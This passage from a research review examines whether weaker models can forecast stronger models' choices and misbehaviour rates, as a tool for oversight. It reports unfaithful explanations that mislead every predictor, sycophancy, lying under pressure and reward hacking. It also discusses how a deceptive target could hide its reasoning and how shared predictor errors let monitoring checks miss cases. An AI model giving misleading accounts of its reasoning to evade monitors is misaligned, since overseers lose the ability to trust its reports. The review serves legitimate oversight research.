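Li and colleagues describe Llama as the weaker explainer overall. Llama fell 25 points short of Qwen's own score when predicting Qwen, while Qwen fell only seven points short of Llama's when predicting Llama. This difference may be unrelated to the capability gap, because the two targets received differently worded hints and Qwen may have reacted to its hint in a way that was easier for Qwen to predict. Neither behavioural task tested a predictor closely related to the target, so the targets' lead in predicting themselves could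 come from similarity, privileged access or both.

Similarity can't explain everything a model reports about itself. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted the internal pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, into a running model and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time, often before the concept could have affected anything it had written. An identical copy reading the same conversation without the insertion would have had nothing to detect. The most capable models Lindsey tested did best, so a weaker predictor may lack more of the relevant information as its targets improve. But detecting an artificial pattern this often is only weak evidence that a model can predict its own choices.

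### The same two models with the opposite result

In August 2026, *Would this change your answer?* ran the cross-trained test on Qwen3-8B and an instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, nearly the same pair that Li and colleagues had used. Its questions were much more varied. An investigating model looked through a target's replies for odd behaviour and edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a short random-number function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only one of 30 after the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

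The predictor read the original conversation and said whether a given edit would change how often the behaviour occurred. The correct answer was yes if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it changed it by at most 15. The researchers trained each model on 23,944 of these questions about itself and, separately, on the same number about the other model.

On new questions (1,497 about Qwen and 1,392 about Llama), the self-trained model did not beat the cross-trained one for either target. All four trained models matched or came close to Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model that had no training on these questions. Training on the target's record therefore made up for most of a very large difference in general ability. This is encouraging for small predictors, although the targets were small too.

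The researchers are unsure why their result differs from Li and colleagues'. They suggest that privileged access may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues also found none when GPT-4o and Llama 70B predicted the effect of hints. They also suggest that both predictors may first have to learn the target's general habits, which would take longer when the questions are varied, so a self-advantage might appear only with more data.

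The form of the behaviour may also matter. In the hint task the target's answer is a single letter, which a copy of the target can work out internally. The August study measures how often a behaviour turns up across many long replies, and no model can work through 30 long replies internally before saying yes or no. This explanation would also fit Binder and colleagues' failure to get good self-predictions for longer outputs.

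Training also moves a model away from the version whose behaviour it is learning to predict, which might hide any advantage it has in predicting itself. To check this, the researchers kept Qwen3-8B very close to its original behaviour in a separate run, but its predictions did not improve.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports a similar result with a far weaker predictor. A linear probe did as well as the models themselves on the paper's self-report tasks. The probe is a simple statistical formula, fitted here to the numbers that represent the prompt's words before the network processes them. If such a simple formula can match the target model, the prompt's wording contains enough information for a weak predictor to answer the question easily, however much more capable the target is. The target's correct reports are then not evidence of privileged access.

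### A comparison without finetuning

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, compared self-prediction with cross-prediction without training any of the models to predict. They used 11 models, including GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B, on four tasks:

- predicting a given word of the model's own reply
- predicting its choice in an ethical dilemma after step-by-step reasoning
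- picking out which of several similar prompts had produced a reply
- guessing a secret word from clues that the model had written earlier

On average, the models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in 50 (p = 0.021).

The result is a reasonable guide to what happens when an overseer simply asks a model for a prediction, but it provides little evidence about whether models have privileged access to themselves. The outside models had not studied any record of the target's behaviour, so their best strategy was often projection, which means assuming that the target shared their own view. Projection works perfectly only when a model predicts itself. It would often have failed for the outside models because Naphade and colleagues generated 750 dilemmas and kept the 196 on which three judging models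 disagreed most.

The paper also compares each target with the average of the other models. A target can beat that average and still predict itself less accurately than the best of the other models, and the average doesn't show how well weaker models predicted stronger ones. The best of the other models may have done well. In one of the paper's tables, a row labelled "Self Introspection" has an average of 64.2%, which is lower than five of the ten models listed, including Llama 3.3 70B at 66.7%. The paper doesn't explain that row, so the comparison is uncertain.

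On dilemmas that called for preference-like choices, GPT-5.2 forecast, without reasoning, how it would divide its probability between two options after reasoning. These forecasts were closer to its later answers than the answers it gave when asked to decide immediately. A model may therefore mispredict another model's reasoned choice if it assumes that choice will match its own first reaction, even if the two models are identical.

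### Modelling others better than oneself

Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, found a task where models are worse at modeling themselves than at modeling others. He tested 28 models released since May 2024 on a text game in which characters walk in and out of a room while objects move between containers. At the end, someone has to name what is in one of the containers. The player can ask or tell another character something, or pass. Asking or telling loses half a point, and a correct answer by the player's team earns one point.

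If the contents might have changed while a player was outside, and that player has to answer, they should ask a teammate. If the teammate was outside and has to answer, the player should tell them. The two cases need almost the same reasoning, and the ten human volunteers handled both well. When models had to act without writing out their reasoning, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any part of the game. Some recent models matched the volunteers at tracking what others knew, but none did notably better than chance at recognising their own possible ignorance. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect at both.

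The game is only indirect evidence about cross-prediction, because the "others" and the model's own part are all characters in a story. The text states everything each character saw, so privileged access would not help. The results show that skill at modelling others can develop without equal skill at modelling oneself. Ackerman's models also went from chance to near-perfect scores on the self-knowledge part once they could reason in writing. This suggests caution about self-prediction scores from tests that forbid written reasoning, such as those by Binder and colleagues and by Naphade and colleagues.

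### Whether a small relative beats a stronger outsider

None of these experiments directly tests the similarity account's prediction for weak predictors. The closest evidence is Li and colleagues' comparison of how well Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B explain Llama-3.1-8B's features. Llama-3-8B, which is slightly older than the target and the same size, scored 77.0, while the much more capable Llama-3.1-70B scored 74.1. Similarity mattered more than capability there, but the target was a small model, and the task was to describe its internal activity rather than to predict its choices.

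The 70B model in the same comparison belongs to the target's family and had much the same training, yet its internal activity was only 21% similar to the target's by the measure in the table. If the difference in size caused that gap, a small model may not resemble a large one from its family in the ways that matter for prediction. Their choices could still be similar even if their internal activity isn't, but the experiment didn't measure that.

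Binder and colleagues' grid gives mixed evidence on whether models predict similar models better. Of the other models tested, GPT-4 predicted GPT-4o best, and both are from OpenAI. But GPT-3.5, also from OpenAI, did worse than Llama 70B, perhaps because it struggled with the question format. Similarity seems to help only if the predictor can already do the task.

A direct test would train three predictors on the same record of a strong target model's choices: a small model from the target's family, a more capable model from another family, and a model nearly identical to the target. Comparing the first two would show whether similarity to the target can outweigh capability. The third would show how much of the target's advantage in predicting itself is due to similarity.

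### Which tasks show a self-advantage

| Task | Outside predictors | Did the target do better on itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Describing internal features (Li and colleagues) | A stronger model, an unrelated model of similar size and close relatives | Yes against the first two, no against close relatives |
| Predicting the effect of patched activity or a removed hint (Li and colleagues) | An unrelated model of similar size, in both directions | Yes |
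| Predicting the effect of varied prompt edits (*Would this change your answer?*) | An unrelated model of similar size, in both directions | No |
| Predicting words, choices, prompts and clues without finetuning (Naphade and colleagues) | The average of other models, both stronger and weaker | Yes, but the outsiders had no record of the target |
| Matching statements about grammar to sentence probabilities (Song and colleagues) | Other open models, including near-identical ones | No |
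| Judging sampling temperature (Song and colleagues) | Other GPT and Gemini models | No, and every judge was at chance |

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that privileged access is possible on certain tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. The table supports this conclusion, although similarity could account for most of the "yes" entries. Mayne and colleagues add some evidence for a self-advantage. In their work, a model's own explanations helped predictors more than explanations by models from other families did, even when those models were stronger.

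A model's advantage in predicting itself is clearest when the answer is short enough for the model to compute internally, such as a letter or the next word. The advantage is missing when the behaviour is spread over long replies, where overseers most need forecasts. On those tasks, the target may have no privileged access to its own behaviour that would put a weaker predictor at a disadvantage, but none of these studies trained a weak model on the long replies of a much stronger one.

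## Small models forecasting frontier models' decisions from their explanations

An overseer may have no record of how a new model behaves, but can usually ask it to explain a decision. Mayne and colleagues measured how much one such explanation helps another model predict the first model's next decision. They used five small or mid-sized models to predict the decisions of 18 target models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were frontier models (the most capable available) when the experiments ran in January 2026.

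This research comes closest so far to directly testing whether weaker models can predict stronger models' choices. Its purpose, though, was to find out whether models explain themselves faithfully, meaning that their explanations describe what their decisions really depended on. The researchers reasoned that a faithful explanation should help a reader predict what the model will do in a similar case.

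### One known decision and one new case

The 7,000 test items come from seven public datasets, 1,000 from each. Six contain short descriptions of people. Depending on the dataset, the target judges whether a patient has heart disease, has diabetes or had a recurrence of breast cancer, whether an employee will soon leave, whether someone in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000, or whether a bank customer opened a savings deposit. The seventh, Moral Machines, consists of dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one group of people or another.

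The researchers found counterfactual questions for the six datasets about people by looking for a second real record very close to the original. Some earlier methods instead had a model edit the description, which can produce impossible people, such as a patient in her thirties whose menopause came after 40.

In one example, the target reads about a man in his forties whose chest pain is not typical of angina. His blood sugar, resting ECG, cholesterol and blood pressure are normal, and exercise does not bring on angina. The target answers that he has no heart disease, explaining that this kind of chest pain makes it much less likely, and also cites the normal results. The counterfactual patient is the same except for borderline high cholesterol and high blood pressure. Two of the target's reasons no longer apply, but the type of chest pain has not changed, so a predictor might reasonably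 expect another "no".

The predictor makes one forecast without the explanation and one with it. For both, the researchers instruct it to follow the assessor's reasoning even where its own would differ. They call the assessor a doctor or an analyst, so the predictor isn't told that it is forecasting a language model, or which one. It can learn about this particular assessor only from a single case.

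### Normalized simulatability gain

Mayne and colleagues measure the value of an explanation by the share of the predictor's errors that it removes, which they call normalized simulatability gain:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the explanation has added 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so the normalized gain is 30%. A gain of 0 means the explanation did not help, and a negative gain means it made the forecasts worse.

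The gain was positive for all 18 targets, ranging from 11% to 37%. The paper shows the accuracy of each predictor on each target only in a chart, so the nearest printed figures are averages over the five predictors. The table gives these for 13 of the targets. Its second column shows how often the target's own answers were correct on the six datasets about people, which is one measure of capability. (Moral Machines has no correct answers.)

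| Target | Target's own accuracy | Predictors' accuracy without explanation | Predictors' accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 67.2% | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.2% | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.8% | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.8% | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.4% | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% |
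| GPT-5 mini | 63.4% | 72.4% | 81.8% | 34.3% |
| GPT-5 nano | 57.5% | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.6% | 72.5% | 81.8% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.1% | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 52.6% | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.5% | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.8% | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 39.2% | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% |

The frontier targets were no harder to predict than the mid-sized ones. The very small models were the hardest to predict, and their explanations helped least. Within the Qwen family, explanations became more useful with each increase in size, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend among the proprietary models. They suggest that size matters only up to a modest level of capability.

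This result is encouraging for the use of weak predictors, but the tasks gave the strong target models little chance to use their extra ability. Even the best targets were right only about two thirds of the time, and none exceeded 61% on heart disease, probably because a few coarse facts about a patient aren't enough to determine the diagnosis. Predicting how a frontier model will repair a large program could be much harder, because its choice might depend on things the predictor can't understand.

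### Which predictors were weaker

Three of the five predictors are open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B and gpt-oss-20b. The other two, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, are proprietary. Qwen3-32B's own accuracy on the six datasets is 12 points below GPT-5.2's, and Gemma 3 27B's is 18 points below. GPT-5 mini is only four points less accurate than GPT-5.2, and Gemini 3 Flash is as accurate as Claude Opus 4.5. There is no such figure for gpt-oss-20b, which was not a target.

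The same five models also predicted the decisions of many weaker models, such as Qwen3-0.6B. Four of the five were also targets, so part of the data is self-prediction. Only the results for the most capable targets are evidence about weak-to-strong prediction, and even those averages include predictions by GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which are not much weaker than those targets on these tasks.

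Mayne and colleagues also averaged the results by predictor. The last two columns of the next table give the rate of false changes, which is the share of the target's kept answers that the predictor had forecast would change.

| Predictor | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | False changes without explanation | False changes with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 38.8% | 20.4% |
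| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 35.4% | 18.2% |
| gemma-3-27B-it | 68.2% | 79.5% | 29.9% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 21.0% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 17.2% | 11.8% |

Explanations removed about a third of the errors of the three open-weight predictors and less than a quarter of the errors of the other two. The gap between the worst and best predictor shrank from 14 points to 7. With explanations, the open-weight models were about as accurate as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were without them.

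The rows may not cover the same targets. Each open-weight model has about 122,000 predictions, while GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash have fewer than 20,000 each. Other counts in the paper suggest that the rows for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash cover only the three GPT-5 targets (nano, mini and 5.2). If so, the averages for those targets imply that the three open-weight predictors scored about 67% on them without explanations and 79% with explanations. This rough estimate is the closest the published figures come to measuring how well small models forecast a single frontier family, and it is similar to the same predictors' scores across all targets.

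Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because the target model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question. To measure this, the researchers sampled repeated answers from Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B, then calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always gave the target's most likely answer. This predictor would have closed 78% of the gap to perfect accuracy for Qwen and 91% for Gemma, or accuracies of about 94% and 97%. The real predictors reached 81% on both, so most of their errors had some other cause. The paper doesn't give this maximum accuracy for the frontier targets.

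### Predicting that nothing will change

Without an explanation, all five predictors expected answers to change more often than they did. They seem to have treated any difference between the two descriptions as a reason for a different answer. Mayne and colleagues emphasise that explanations reduce this bias, by roughly half in the open-weight predictors.

A much simpler predictor, one that always forecast the same answer as before, would remove the bias because it would never make a false change. Its accuracy would equal the share of pairs in which the target kept its answer. If that share were 80%, it would beat every predictor without explanations and all three open-weight predictors that had them. The error rates in the table allow for this, since they imply only that the share is at most about 90%. Above that, Qwen3-32B's false changes alone would exceed its total number of errors.

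Whether the explanations helped Qwen3-32B predict switches depends on how often the targets kept their answers. If they kept 80%, as assumed above, the fall in false changes alone would have raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by almost 15 points. Its accuracy rose by only 12, so it must have become worse at spotting the cases where the target did switch. If the targets kept fewer than about 65% of their answers, the explanations helped it predict both kept and switched answers. The difference matters to an overseer because unexpected switches are often the ones worth predicting.

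### A target's own explanation and another model's

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even one written by a different model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each target model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They used the top three models from each family and excluded predictors related to the model that wrote the explanation.

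In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman in her thirties would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed that she had been there for less than three years, while Sonnet's stressed her low pay and junior position, given her age and degree. In the counterfactual question, she had a postgraduate degree and had been at the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors forecast each model's new answer correctly when given its own explanation and incorrectly when given the other model's.

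On average the difference was much smaller. For the GPT-5 family, the normalized gain was 35.9% with the target's own explanations and 31.7% with explanations from outside models. The target's own explanations gave a larger gain in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, and every difference was statistically significant. This was true of the Qwen targets too, although many of the outside explanations came from stronger models.

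Mayne and colleagues take this advantage as evidence of privileged access, but it has other possible explanations. A target that reasons before answering can draw on that reasoning when it explains itself, though this can't be the whole reason, because the Gemma models don't reason before answering and still had a small advantage. In a forum summary of the paper, Mayne, Kang and colleagues add that models may have learnt facts about themselves in training, for example because long tasks reward a model for planning around its own abilities. Similarity could also explain the advantage, as in the other tests of privileged access, because the researchers excluded explanations by models closely related to the target.

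For weak predictors, the small size of the advantage from the target's own explanations matters more than its cause. Outside explanations produced 88% to 95% of the gain that the target's own did, so most of the gain came from information that another capable model could supply after seeing only the question and the answer. An overseer who distrusts the target could ask a different model to explain its decisions and lose little accuracy on average, though the saleswoman case shows that accuracy on a particular question can be lost entirely.

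Weak predictors also don't seem to need the target's full reasoning. With the Qwen targets, a final explanation of about 135 words helped more than the written-out reasoning, which was over five times as long. The researchers suggest this is because the explanation names the important factors directly, while a predictor has to search for them in the reasoning.

### Moral choices

Explanations helped least on Moral Machines, the questions closest to preferences. The normalized gain, averaged over all targets, was 6.0% on Moral Machines, compared with 42.8% on diabetes. The advantage of a target's own explanations over another model's also shrank to 0.9 points on Moral Machines.

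Explanations of moral choices made forecasts worse for all four Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models. The normalized gain for Gemma 3 12B was −30.4%, meaning predictors made about 30% more errors after reading its explanations. For example, a predictor that was right 70% of the time without the explanations would be right about 61% of the time with them.

A second test on a value-laden subject, social stereotypes, gave similar results. One question, for example, asked whether a professor or a truck driver is incompetent, given a text that supports only one answer or neither. The gain was 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for each on the main datasets.

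One possible reason is that models learn in training to give principled explanations for such choices, whether or not those principles determine what they choose. But the test items also differed. The moral dilemmas had no fixed list of features, so the researchers generated 15,000 scenarios and paired those that had the same types of character in different numbers. In many scenarios, the two groups are the same size and differ only in sex or age, which may leave the target model with no stable reason for its choice. In one such case, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing arbitrarily, which may have been honest but doesn't help a predictor.

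The result still limits how far the main finding extends, because the explanations that made small predictors useful for forecasting how a model will classify a patient did little for them on the moral dilemmas. The patient task tests whether the predictor can follow the model's judgement, while the dilemmas come closer to testing whether it can predict what the model values.

### Explanations that mislead every predictor

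Mayne and colleagues also counted the cases in which all five predictors made the wrong forecast after reading the explanation. These "highly misleading" explanations made up 15.1% of the total for Qwen3-0.6B and 12.9% for Gemma 3 1B. Among the eight larger targets they examined, the rate ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 8.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and was 7.7% for GPT-5.2.

In one dilemma, the car could carry straight on into a barrier, killing two male doctors, a male executive and another man inside it, or swerve and kill four women with the same occupations who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to carry straight on. It explained that keeping to the current course is generally better than swerving into people outside the vehicle, even if they are crossing illegally. The researchers then swapped the sexes, putting the women in the car and the men on the crossing. By its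 own reasoning, GPT-5.2 should have carried straight on again, but it swerved. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation, citing a principle of not actively causing harm, and also swerved after the swap.

Sex looks like the real reason, but this one case can't prove it. Each target answered each question only once, and a model without a firm view could switch by chance. Both models switched in the same direction, which makes chance less likely.

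Misleading explanations seem to come more often from models' trouble describing how they weigh complicated factors than from hidden social bias. Mayne and colleagues found that, on the income questions, explanations were 1.6 times as likely to mislead every predictor when education changed as when it didn't, and 1.3 times as likely when occupation changed. Changes in race, sex or age made little difference. There are exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, predicted a high income for a white, never-married executive and a low one for a black, divorced executive, after an explanation that mentioned neither race nor marital status.

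An explanation counts as "highly misleading" if all five predictors were wrong with it, even if some or all of them would also have been wrong without it. The rates therefore don't show how often explanations caused the errors, although the term suggests they do.

These shared errors are a problem for any plan to use several weak predictors to check one another, because an overseer looking for disagreement would miss them. When given explanations, the average predictor was wrong about GPT-5.2's decisions 18% of the time. If the five predictors' errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong together in about one case in 5,000. They were all wrong in about one case in 13, and these cases made up more than two fifths of the average predictor's errors.

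The target's stated confidence also only weakly indicates when a prediction will be wrong. Explanations helped more when the frontier targets reported high confidence, but across all targets the predictors' final accuracy was nearly the same for high-confidence answers (79.4%) and medium-confidence answers (78.8%). It fell to 63.9% for low-confidence answers, which made up only 2% of the total.

All of these explanations came from models with no evident reason to deceive. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether the results would hold for a model that deliberately hid its reasoning. This is a serious gap for weak-to-strong prediction, because the weaker model relies on evidence written by the stronger one. A deceptive target could presumably raise the rate of misleading explanations well above 8%.

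### Whether predictors bypass the explanation

A predictor might also score well without using the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) raised this objection. In its experiments, four language models predicted how text classifiers would label new texts, for example whether they would label a film review positive or negative, or which profession they would assign to a short biography.

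In the simplest version, the predictors saw only a description of the task and the names of the categories, yet they matched the classifier more than 70% of the time on several datasets. The researchers had chosen the texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A predictor that always gave the correct label would therefore have scored only 50%, and reaching 70% required matching at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. The predictors knew nothing about the classifier, so they must have made many of the same mistakes themselves, which is a form of projection.

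Adding explanations then changed few of the predictions. One method explained the label "dentist" with words that count in its favour, such as "teeth" and "dentistry", and another with words that count against it, such as "professor" and "faculty". The predictors' average score on those biographies was 71.2% with either method. Explicitly telling them to simulate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

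Replacing the category names with labels such as "Class 1" prevents a predictor from answering the question directly, but Poché and colleagues showed that it creates a different shortcut. They wrote a mock explanation that revealed only which category each label stood for and nothing about how the classifier worked, and it beat all the genuine concept-based explanations. They do not claim that predictors ignore explanations altogether, since explanations helped most on the hardest dataset, where the categories were easily confused emotions such as anger and annoyance.

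The predictors in Mayne and colleagues' experiment could have taken the first shortcut and diagnosed the counterfactual patient themselves, which casts doubt on the raw accuracies. The 82% accuracy in predicting GPT-5.2 may partly reflect that language models judge patients and employees in similar ways. Knowing the correct answers would not have been enough, because GPT-5.2 was correct only 67% of the time on the datasets about people, and a predictor that was always correct would have matched it no more often than that. Shared mistakes would have had to account for the rest, as they did with the classifiers.

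The objection is weaker against the normalized gain, because a predictor that ignored the explanation would tend to make the same forecast with or without it, and its gain would be close to zero. Accuracy rose by 11 or 12 points in the three open-weight predictors, so they were clearly responding to the explanations. One likely reason these results differ from Poché and colleagues' is that Mayne and colleagues' predictors read an explanation of a nearly identical case, whereas the explanations in Poché and colleagues' study concerned other texts or the classifiers' categories in general.

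An explanation can help without teaching the predictor how the target decides, for example by persuading the predictor to stick with the first answer. Poché and colleagues recommend testing more cases in which the target is wrong, because its behaviour is more distinctive there. For GPT-5.2, this would mean checking whether its explanations still help small predictors on the one-third of questions it gets wrong, and reporting separate results for cases where GPT-5.2 switched its answer and cases where it did not.

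## Forecasting behaviour rates across nine evaluations

An overseer often needs to know how frequently a model will misbehave in each kind of situation, and can't learn this from a forecast of one decision. Blandfort and Pawar compared fifteen ways of forecasting these rates, using nine public evaluations covering subjects from exam knowledge and demographic bias to lying under pressure, breaking company policy and blackmail.

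Their pool has twelve entries. Six are small or mid-sized models: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen3.7-Plus. The other six are three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each entered twice, without reasoning and with a low level of it. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether a model's description of its own behaviour is really about that model. This required comparing self-descriptions with outside forecasts, and some of the outside predictors were weaker than their targets.

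### Conditions, rates and noise ceilings

In the sycophancy evaluation, each condition is one MMLU subject, and its rate is the share of correct answers that the target abandons under pushback. The target answers 20 questions in each of 57 subjects. The researchers used 34 subjects to choose prompts and settings, and scored the forecasts on the other 23.

Correlation measures whether forecasts rise and fall with the rate at which the target gives way in different subjects, but not how close they are to the actual rates. If the measured rates in three subjects are 40%, 60% and 80%, forecasts of 10%, 20% and 30% have a correlation of 1. Blandfort and Pawar therefore report the size of the errors separately.

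When asked how often it would give way, Llama 3.3 70B answered 0% for every subject, so an overseer could not learn from its answers where it was weak. After it saw the exact questions, its forecasts correlated with its behaviour at +0.20. The cross-model mean, which is the average behaviour of the other models in the same subjects, correlated with Llama's behaviour at +0.37 and can be computed without asking Llama anything.

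Even a perfect predictor would not score 1, because the measured rates contain luck. A model that would abandon 30% of its answers in the long run could easily abandon 20% or 40% of a sample of 20. The noise ceiling is the correlation that a predictor would get if it knew the long-run rates exactly. To estimate it, the researchers simulated pairs of repeat measurements and calculated how well the two members of a pair agreed:

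ceiling = √(correlation between two repeat measurements)

The ceiling is the square root of the correlation between repeat measurements because both measurements contain noise, while a perfect forecast contains none. If the repeats correlate at 0.64, the ceiling is 0.8, and a forecast that scores 0.4 has reached half of it. The researchers dropped any combination of model and evaluation where the repeats would correlate below 0.5 or where the target's rate never varied. This left 93 of the 108 combinations.

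### From self-report to the cross-model mean

The table gives the main results, averaged over models and evaluations. The last column is the median fraction of the noise ceiling that each method reached.

| Who answers, and from what | Mean correlation | Fraction of ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| The target, about itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| The target, about "capable AI agents in general", from the same description | +0.16 | 0.16 |
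| The target, about itself, from its measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 | 0.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, about the target, from the same measured rates | +0.28 | 0.34 |
| The target, about itself, from the exact test questions | +0.24 | 0.27 |
| The target, about AI agents in general, from the exact questions | +0.28 | 0.36 |
| The other models, each about itself, from the exact questions (averaged) | +0.35 | 0.47 |
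| Nobody: the other models' measured behaviour (the cross-model mean) | +0.53 | 0.69 |

More information improved the forecasts. But when the target model was shown the exact questions, it predicted its own behaviour no better when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. The difference of 0.03 in favour of the general question could be due to chance. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave and very little knowledge of their own peculiarities.

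The +0.35 correlation for other models' answers about themselves overstates how well a single outside model predicts the target, because averaging many answers cancels out individual errors and the target has only its own answer. In the fairer comparison between single models, a model's answers about itself correlated at +0.27 with its own behaviour and at +0.25 with another model's, so it had almost no advantage in predicting itself.

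One result weakly suggests that targets contribute something beyond the cross-model mean. After the researchers removed what that mean explained, the targets' forecasts from the exact questions still correlated with the remaining behaviour at +0.12. This may reflect self-knowledge, or the forecasts may draw on something in the questions that would have helped any forecaster.

The cross-model mean is the best predictor by a wide margin, but it is hard to use where forecasts matter most. To compute it for a new situation, someone has to build a test and run other models through it, and they could then usually run the target model too. Blandfort and Pawar treat it as a measure of how much behaviour models share, and say that self-predictions don't have to beat it.

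### Claude Sonnet 4 as an outside analyst

A weaker model with access to records is closer to what an overseer could use. Here that model was Claude Sonnet 4, which received each target's name and measured rates in some conditions, then forecast the target's rates in the rest. The targets did worse when they forecast their own rates from the same records, scoring +0.19 against Sonnet 4's +0.28. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.02 to 0.19.

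More than half of that lead comes from MASK, which measures how often a model under pressure asserts something it doesn't believe. The analyst scored +0.66 on MASK and the targets +0.21, but on only nine test conditions. On sycophancy and reward hacking, the analyst and the targets scored about the same.

Claude Sonnet 4 may also read records better than the small models do. To remove that difference, Blandfort and Pawar had each of the six small models read the records of all six, including its own. The forecasts correlated with behaviour at +0.24 when a model read its own record and at +0.25 when it read another's. A record of behaviour was therefore as useful to other models as to the model that produced it, at least among models of broadly similar ability.

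The record matters because the predictors knew little without it. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 only the names of the six small models, its forecasts for each model fitted the other five about as well. The small models did no better when asked about each other by name. On exam accuracy, every other small model predicted Llama 3.3 70B better than Llama predicted itself (correlations of +0.29 to +0.50, against +0.07). This seems to have been luck or general knowledge of which subjects are hard, since across all pairs the models forecast themselves and others about equally badly (+0.16 and +0.15).

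### Forecasts of the three frontier models

The results relevant to weak-to-strong prediction are in the appendices, where Blandfort and Pawar break down the scores by target. Claude Sonnet 4 read each target's record in two formats, as a series of worked examples and as one block of text. For comparison, the last column gives each target's forecasts of its own behaviour, made using the exact test questions.

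| Target | Analyst, worked examples | Analyst, block of text | Cross-model mean | Target on itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.13 | +0.20 | +0.35 | +0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reasoning | +0.27 | +0.26 | +0.40 | +0.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.40 | +0.46 | +0.60 | +0.21 |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.65 | +0.35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +0.35 | +0.32 | +0.42 | +0.15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning | +0.42 | +0.35 | +0.71 | +0.28 |
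| Average of the six frontier entries | +0.33 | +0.31 | +0.52 | +0.27 |
| Average of the six smaller entries | +0.25 | +0.30 | +0.54 | +0.22 |

The frontier models were no harder to forecast than the small ones. The analyst's correlations were slightly higher for the frontier models, and those of the cross-model mean were about the same for both groups. For GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the analyst mostly predicted the target's behaviour better than the target predicted its own, even though the target had seen the exact questions.

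The forecasts are poor in absolute terms. A correlation of 0.33 accounts for about a ninth of the variation between conditions, and one of 0.52 accounts for a little over a quarter. An overseer who used Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts to decide where to test GPT-5.5 first would do better than chance but miss many of the worst conditions.

The size of the capability gap is also unclear. The researchers call Claude Sonnet 4 mid-tier but give no score for it on any measure of capability. It is weaker by generation than Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model in the same line, but how it compares with DeepSeek V4 Pro without reasoning is less certain.

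For each frontier entry, the cross-model mean averages ten other entries, the six from small models and the four from the other two frontier models, so it isn't purely a forecast from weaker models. When GPT-5.5 is the target, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro supply four of the ten. An average over the small models alone would show how much the frontier models contribute, but the paper doesn't report one.

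The rows aren't strictly comparable, since each averages only the evaluations in which that target's behaviour varied enough to score. For example, the cross-model mean scores +0.71 when predicting DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning and +0.42 without, but the difference is only 0.06 on the evaluations that count for both settings. The figure with reasoning leaves out the airline policy test, where the cross-model mean does worst, because DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning never broke the policy.

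Of the three frontier models, the analyst predicted Claude Sonnet 5 worst, although the same developer made both the analyst and Claude Sonnet 5. If similarity between models mattered most, Claude Sonnet 5 should have been the easiest to predict. The cross-model mean was also least accurate for Claude Sonnet 5, so it may be the least typical of the three.

### How much of a behaviour belongs to one model

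A predictor that knows only how AI models behave in general will do well on behaviour that all models share. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much is left over for each evaluation:

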